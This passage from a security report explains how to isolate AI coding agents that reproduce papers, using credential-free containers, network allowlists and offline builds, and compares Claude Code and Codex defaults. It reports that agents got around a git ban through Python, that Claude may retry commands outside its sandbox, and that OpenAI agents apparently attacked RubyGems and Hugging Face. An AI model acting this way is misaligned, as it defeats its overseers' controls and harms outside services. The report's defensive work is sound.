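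The environment should therefore hold no standing credentials, meaning keys that stay valid after the task ends. If a task needs a key, the laboratory can issue one that expires with the task and permits only one kind of action. Downloading a restricted model, for example, needs only read access. Hugging Face asked participants in the ICML challenge for write access so that their agents could publish, but a harness could instead upload the finished work after the run.

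Limiting the agent's file access keeps the rest of the researcher's machine out of its reach. The agent needs the paper's repository, any input data (as read-only files) and somewhere to write results, but not the researcher's home directory.

The next layer is a list of permitted network addresses, with every other connection blocked. A program outside the environment should enforce the list, so that code inside can't change it. Permitted sites can still be a risk, because many that supply downloads also accept uploads. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can give malicious code a way to send data out. The block also has to cover every kind of traffic, because a filter for web traffic alone would miss DNS queries, which the fake `torchtriton` package used to send out stolen files.

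Downloading and running the project in separate stages closes most of that gap. The harness first fetches the code, packages and weights in an environment that has network access but no secrets or private data. Keys aren't safe in this stage because pip may have to run a source package's build script to determine its dependencies. The harness then cuts the connection, and the agent builds and runs the project offline. If a run fails because a package is missing, the harness can fetch it from outside and pass it in.

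### Containers and virtual machines

A container is a set of ordinary processes that the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, isolates from the rest of the system. All the containers on a machine share that kernel, so a flaw in it can let malicious code escape its container. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, so code that takes over that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine.

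Careless settings can undo a container's protection even if the kernel has no flaws. Anthropic points out that a program with access to Docker's control socket, which is used to manage the containers on a machine, effectively has access to the host. An agent might well request this access, since many research projects use Docker.

Anthropic describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation, and OpenAI's *Sandbox security* also recommends isolated computing such as virtual machines. For credential theft, though, which credentials are in the environment matters more than how well it is isolated. The LiteLLM malware took keys that it could read, and it would have found them just as easily if they had been stored in a virtual machine where it was running.

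### One malicious package in three settings

Suppose a researcher's agent installs a package that, like LiteLLM 1.82.8, steals every credential it can find and tries to leave a program behind. The researcher has an SSH key for a computing cluster, cloud credentials, a Hugging Face token with write access and a key for a paid model service.

| Where the package runs | What the attacker gets | What the laboratory has to do |
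|---|---|---|
| The researcher's ordinary account | All four credentials, unpublished files and continuing access to the laptop | Rebuild the laptop, replace every key, and check the cluster and cloud accounts for intruders |
| A container with the Hugging Face token, the model key and an open network | Those two keys and the project's files | Delete the container, replace two keys and check both accounts |
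| A container with no keys and no open network | Nothing | Delete the container and discard the results |

In the second case, the attacker could use the Hugging Face token to replace the researcher's published models, and the harm would spread to anyone who downloads them.

In the third case the malware still runs, and the laboratory loses the computing time and can't trust the results. But noticing the malware quickly matters much less than it does for the other two laboratories, because an attacker already has their keys. This assumes that the malware can't escape the container and that the network block has no gaps.

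### Keys the agent can use but not read

Keeping credentials out of the container raises a practical problem, because a harness running inside it normally needs a key to reach its language model. Vyskočil and colleagues write that the key has to be hidden from the program that is supposed to use it. Their open-source system, Terok, keeps the key in a vault outside the container. The agent sends its request without the real key, and a proxy adds the key on the way to the model provider.

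Malicious code can't copy a key that never enters the container. It could presumably still send its own requests through the proxy while the task is running, so the key should have a spending limit.

Terok gives each task its own container and blocks outgoing connections to addresses that are not on the task's list. When the agent tries a new address, Terok notifies the user, who can allow or refuse the connection. The agent works only with a local copy of the project's main repository, and a person decides which changes to pass on.

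Vyskočil and colleagues treat the agent, the text it reads and the code it writes as untrusted, but trust the host's kernel and the container software. The design therefore doesn't cover container escapes, although users can switch to a small virtual machine as an experimental option. The paper reports no tests against malicious packages.

Terok limits what commands can reach, rather than which commands the agent may run. To explain this choice, Vyskočil and colleagues cite reports of agents that got around a ban on the `git` command by using git from a Python script.

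### What Claude Code and Codex do by default

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Anthropic's documentation describe quite different starting points:

| Agent, with date of the documentation | Isolation | Network | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's machine, June 2026 | On; commands can write only to the workspace | Off | Users can make chosen files unreadable |
| Codex cloud, June 2026 | Container | On during set-up, off once the agent starts | Secrets available only during set-up |
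| Claude Code on the user's machine, October 2026 | Off; optional sandbox for shell commands | The user's normal access | Readable |
| Claude Code cloud, November 2026 | Virtual machine | A default list of permitted addresses | GitHub token kept outside |

Without its sandbox, Claude Code on a laptop relies on trust and approval prompts, which don't limit what a command can access once the user approves it. Approval steps also didn't lead Shan's agents to verify anything.

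Turning on Claude Code's sandbox restricts where commands can write, and the list of permitted domains starts empty. But by default, commands can still read nearly the whole computer, including credential files, because Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to hide, so the user has to name each one. Claude Code can then block access to it or, in many cases, show the command a placeholder and insert the real key outside the sandbox, much as Terok does.

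The sandbox also covers only shell commands, so tool servers and hooks still run with the user's full access. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, and if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it. Users can turn off both fallbacks and should do so for unattended runs. For runs with no permission prompts, Anthropic says to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program.

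Codex's defaults are safer for a laptop, but the agent has to ask the user for network access to install a package. If the user agrees, both the installer and the package's build script can get that access.

The cloud version of Codex has a similar weak point. It installs dependencies during set-up, the only stage that has both secrets and an open network by default. A malicious installation script could therefore steal the secrets and send them out. Laboratories should leave secrets out of this stage unless a private package requires one.

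Users who turn on network access for the agent can choose a preset list of allowed domains. In May 2026, the list in OpenAI's *Agent internet access* had 71 domains. It included `github.com` and `google.com`, which are broad enough that data could leave through them, but not the Hugging Face or PyTorch sites that machine-learning projects often need. OpenAI acknowledges that finding the right domains can take trial and error. Users can also block the request types that normally upload data, although a download request can still carry a little data in its URL.

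OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a development container with its own sandbox off, a malicious project could take anything in the container, including the Codex credentials. OpenAI therefore advises doing this only with trusted repositories, so the setup is unsuitable for an agent that reproduces strangers' papers.

### The Five Eyes advice

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued joint guidance on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists loading new packages at runtime as a risk because it exposes agents to more untrusted code. The agencies recommend isolated environments, the fewest possible privileges, and credentials that expire when the job is complete. They also say agents should not be able to write to their own logs,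 which would protect the download records a laboratory needs after an attack.

The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive material. Reproducing a paper with public data on an isolated machine could reasonably qualify, but doing the same job on a laptop with access to patient records would not.

Some of the guidance fits research less well. The agencies want organisations to verify that every outside component comes from a trusted source, which would exclude most papers' code. They also suggest requiring human approval for outgoing network connections and other actions where mistakes could be serious. An agent that installs a hundred packages would generate too many approval requests, so approving a short list of addresses before the run is more realistic. The guidance is based on expert judgement and doesn't include tests of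 how well these measures work.

### What isolation costs researchers

Containers are attractive to researchers who need GPUs because they can normally use the host's graphics driver directly. Terok, for example, offers a ready-made container environment for Nvidia's GPUs. A virtual machine usually needs a GPU assigned to it, which takes more work and makes the GPU harder to share. However, a container with GPU access exposes the host's driver to whatever code runs inside it.

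Disposable environments also download the same files repeatedly. If 1,000 runs each fetched the same 10-gigabyte model, they would transfer 10 terabytes, which would take about 22 hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection at full speed. A shared store of downloaded files avoids this, but runs should have read-only access to it. If they could write to it, one malicious project could plant files for the next, much as the TanStack attacker did with a build cache.

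Ordinary tools may also stop working in a sandbox. Docker is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, and most database programs can't connect from inside it, even to a permitted address. Each failure gives the user or the agent a reason to run commands outside the sandbox.

Licensed and confidential data is harder to handle. The laboratory can download the data itself and give the agent a read-only copy, so the login never enters the environment. But the environment then contains data worth stealing, which makes the offline stage essential. Even then, the files the agent reads go to the company that runs its model, and Anthropic states that a sandbox doesn't change this. If the licence forbids such sharing, the laboratory must either run a model on its own machines, which Terok supports, or keep the agent away from the data.

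### Results that leave the sandbox

Isolation doesn't stop malicious code from tampering with a run's results. Code that can't steal anything could still change a score, and the researcher might then publish that score as a successful reproduction. No public report describes this happening to an agent, and criminals have more to gain from stealing keys.

The Five Eyes agencies advise confirming the important parts of an agent's output against several sources. Repeating the run is a poor check because the same bad package would probably produce the same wrong number. It is better to rewrite the analysis from the paper's description, as Kohler and colleagues' agents did, and run it with different libraries where possible.

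Output files can also carry an attack out of the sandbox. A pickle file or script from the sandbox is as dangerous on the researcher's laptop as one from a stranger. Plain numbers, text and safetensors files are safer to export. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed session with write access to the harness's configuration files could leave settings that run outside the sandbox in the next session, so the user should review every writable folder after an unattended run.

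A human needs to review code changes, so Terok holds them in its local repository. Vyskočil and colleagues admit that this review isn't trivial, especially if the agent is hiding something.

### Protecting everyone else

The agent itself can also harm outsiders. OpenAI agents attacked the package registry RubyGems in May 2026 and Hugging Face about two months later, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the RubyGems incident and said its agents had been carrying out benign tasks. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company set out steps to strengthen security, monitoring and alignment.

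The limits that protect a laboratory's keys also restrain an agent that misbehaves, provided they cover outgoing traffic and the agent can't change them. A package server that only allows downloads lets the agent install what it needs but not publish anything. If the environment contains no publishing token, a worm like Shai-Hulud also couldn't use the laboratory's account to infect other people's machines.
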